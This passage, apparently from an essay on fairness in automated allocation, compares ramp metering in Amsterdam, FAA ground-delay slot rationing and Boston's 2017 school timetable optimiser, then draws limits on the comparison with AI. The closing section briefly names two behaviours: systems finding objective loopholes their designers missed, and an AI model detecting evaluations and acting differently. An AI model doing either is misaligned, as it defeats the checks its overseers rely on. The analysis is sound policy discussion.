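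The researchers simulated Amsterdam's 32-kilometre ring road ten times for each method. METALINE, in the table, is an established method that coordinates ramps centrally. The last column shows the new method's best setting, which takes account of three ramps on either side.

| | No meters | ALINEA | METALINE | C-EQ-ALINEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total delay | 3,591 hours | 2,230 hours | 2,079 hours | 1,479 hours |
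| Average of the ramps' delays | 283 s | 179 s | 186 s | 125 s |
| Average delay at the worst ramp | 550 s | 330 s | 325 s | 259 s |
| Gini coefficient between ramps | 0.264 | 0.235 | 0.222 | 0.189 |
| Vehicles that set off | 44,994 | 44,812 | 43,555 | 40,798 |

These figures show no trade-off between fairness and delay, since delay is both lower and more equal, but they may leave out some of the waiting. The last row shows that about 4,000 fewer vehicles set off under C-EQ-ALINEA than under ALINEA, and Riehl and colleagues do not explain what happened to them. They may have been stuck behind full ramps, because the method ignores how many cars a ramp can hold. If each of them waited just over 11 minutes outside the simulated network, the advantage over ALINEA would disappear.

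The method is also sensitive to its settings. With one neighbour on either side and distance weighted differently, total delay was higher than under ALINEA, and delays were less equal than with no meters. This may be partly because the extra term evens out the number of cars admitted, which is only a proxy for how long they wait. Two ramps that each admit 400 cars an hour will have very different queues if 600 cars an hour arrive at one and 400 at the other.

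### Landing slots in bad weather

When fog or storms reduce the number of planes that can land at an airport, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) holds flights on the ground at their departure airports and has to decide which ones wait.

Its earlier procedure, Grover-Jack, assigned landing slots according to when airlines said their planes could leave. According to Kellogg Insight, a business school magazine, an airline that reported a mechanical problem had the weather delay added to the mechanical one, so airlines did not report these problems. Slots then went unused while other planes waited.

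The replacement, ration-by-schedule, ignores what airlines report when it first divides up the slots. Ball, Vossen and Hoffman (2003), in *An Analysis of Resource Rationing Methods for Collaborative Decision Making*, set it out in two steps: list the flights in order of their original scheduled arrival, then give each in turn the earliest free slot. A further procedure, called compression, fills the gaps that cancellations leave. In this example, adapted from theirs, bad weather has cut landings from one a minute to one every two minutes, and the letters stand for airlines:

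| Flight | Scheduled arrival | Slot by schedule | Slot after A2 is cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 |
| A2 | 12:01 | 12:02 | – |
| B1 | 12:02 | 12:04 | 12:02 |
| C1 | 12:03 | 12:06 | 12:04 |
| B2 | 12:04 | 12:08 | 12:06 |
| D1 | 12:05 | 12:10 | 12:10 |
| C2 | 12:06 | 12:12 | 12:12 |
| A3 | 12:07 | 12:14 | 12:08 |

Airline A's next flight can't arrive by 12:02, so B1 takes that slot, C1 takes B1's and B2 takes C1's. This frees the 12:08 slot, which A3 can use. Airline A saves six minutes by reporting its cancellation, and three other flights land earlier too. Airlines accepted the system in large part because reporting a cancellation no longer put them at a disadvantage, and because they kept control over which of their own flights used their slots.

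The rule is also fair in a precise sense, because nobody can shorten one flight's delay without giving another flight a delay at least as long as the first flight's original delay. But the FAA exempts planes already in the air and flights from distant airports, so the remaining flights absorb all the delay. Ball and colleagues found that at Boston's Logan airport in early 2001, these exemptions added 11 minutes of delay per flight for one airline and 18 for another. Counting the exempt flights' slots against their airlines' shares would have cut the added delays to 2 and 5 minutes.

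### What fairness costs in the air

Exempting long flights makes sense because it can reduce the average delay. Suppose a five-hour flight and a one-hour flight are both due at 2pm, and fog means one must be an hour late. If the long flight waits, it sits at the gate from 9am to 10am and loses that hour even if the fog lifts at 11am. The short flight would not start waiting until 1pm. If there is a 40% chance that the fog clears by then, making the short flight wait causes an average delay of 36 minutes instead of 60.

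*Ground Delay Program Planning Under Uncertainty Based on the Ration-by-Distance Principle* shows that, under certain assumptions, always favouring longer flights gives the lowest expected delay. But it also treats airlines very unequally, because those with many short routes are delayed again and again. The paper therefore recommends limiting how far the allocation can favour long flights.

Airlines have been able to insist on such limits. *An Incentive Compatible, Efficient Market for Air Traffic Flow Management* (2013) quotes researchers who say that most proposals for dramatically cutting delay costs remain unused, ostensibly because of fairness. If fairness is the reason, it is expensive, but the word "ostensibly" leaves room for other obstacles. In models where airlines can swap slots with each other, delay is spread more evenly with almost no increase in the total, so fairness need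 not be expensive in principle.

Passengers have had less influence. Ration-by-schedule treats a plane with 50 people aboard the same as one with 300, much as SCOOT treated a full bus like any other vehicle. Jacquillat's *Passenger-centric Ground Delay Programs* found in simulations that accounting for passengers and their connections could significantly reduce passenger delays while adding little to the cost of flight delays. Hanowsky and Sussman's *Design of Ground Delay Programs Considering the Stakeholder Perspective* (2016) concludes that passengers get less consideration than their importance warrants.

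Changing the rationing rule could also change the traffic. *Minimizing the Pain in Air Transportation* suggests that rationing slots by passenger numbers would encourage airlines to fly larger planes less often. This might reduce delays, but passengers would have fewer departures to choose from.

### Boston's school timetable

Boston's public schools start at different times so that one bus can serve several schools in a morning. In 2017 MIT researchers Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin built an optimiser to choose the times. The city's main goals, which were public, were lower transport costs, fewer young children finishing late in the afternoon, and later starts for teenagers, who lose sleep when school begins early.

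The timetable published that December changed the start time at most schools. High schools generally moved later and many elementary schools moved earlier, some to 7:15am, which would have sent young children home in the early afternoon. Parents protested, and the superintendent withdrew the plan before the end of the month.

People disagree about what went wrong. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, argued that the algorithm had done what school officials asked, so critics should focus on the officials. Some defenders of the plan blamed better-off families, who had more of the convenient start times under the old timetable and were good at making themselves heard. Many parents said they couldn't rearrange their work and childcare. Rearranging would have been hardest for low-paid workers with fixed shifts.

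The two accounts are compatible, since the old timetable could have been unfair and the new one still too disruptive. The stated goals were totals for the whole city, but each family judged the plan by what happened at its own school. Publishing the goals gave parents little warning of the effect on their own school, because they could not see which schools' times would change until the optimiser had run.

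### Why some groups got changes sooner

Five differences help to explain how each group fared:

| | Pedestrians at signals | Drivers at ramp meters | Airlines | Boston families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the system sense them? | Often only as one button press | Yes, with detectors on ramps | Yes, from schedules | Enrolment, but not work or childcare |
| Can they leave? | They can cross on red or give up walking | They can use local streets or travel at another time | They can cancel flights but not avoid the airport | Few can easily change school |
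| Are they organised? | Small campaign groups | Not at first, but they gained a senator | Yes, with expert staff | Quickly, through schools |
| Are losses visible? | Single waits are, but total delay is not | Yes, as queues | Yes, flight by flight | Yes, before the change took effect |
| Is a change easy to reverse? | Yes, by changing settings | Yes, within a day | Only with wide agreement | Yes before term, but not once families have adapted |

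Sensing matters less than the history of SCOOT and SCATS might suggest. Minnesota already had queue detectors on its ramps in 2000, but its control method did not limit the queues. The FAA could likewise get passenger numbers from airlines.

Organisation and visible losses seem to matter more. Airlines and their passengers wait for the same slots, but only the airlines won a rule designed to treat them fairly. Boston's parents stopped a plan within weeks because every family could look up its own loss, while the teenagers who would have slept longer had no comparable campaign. An organised group can therefore correct an objective that ignores it, or block a change that would help others more, but four cases are too few to show which is more common.

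When drivers give up on a slow ramp, the queue there gets shorter, which can hide the problem. Those drivers may also lengthen other people's journeys on local streets. Long waits at a crossing can likewise hide a problem by deterring people from walking.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

These cases are a reasonable guide to AI that divides one measurable thing, such as minutes or slots, among people who all want it. They are a poorer guide to a general-purpose assistant, whose users want many different things that share no common unit. There may be no equivalent of total delay to calculate, and helping one user does not necessarily hurt another.

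These systems could also take very few actions. A ramp meter can only change a light, so engineers could list everything it might do and set a limit on the result. A more general system has far more ways to satisfy its objective. Even a narrow system can find one its designers missed, as the car that stopped on the ramp in the earlier motorway simulation shows. A capable AI model may also be able to distinguish an evaluation from normal operation, which a ramp meter cannot do, and may behave differently as a result.

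Minnesota's experiment would be especially hard to repeat with an AI model that thousands of organisations use for different purposes. The state owned every meter, could switch them all off on the same day, and knew which roads to watch. No single authority can turn off such an AI model everywhere for eight weeks and compare the results, and many of the people it affects may not know that it was involved.
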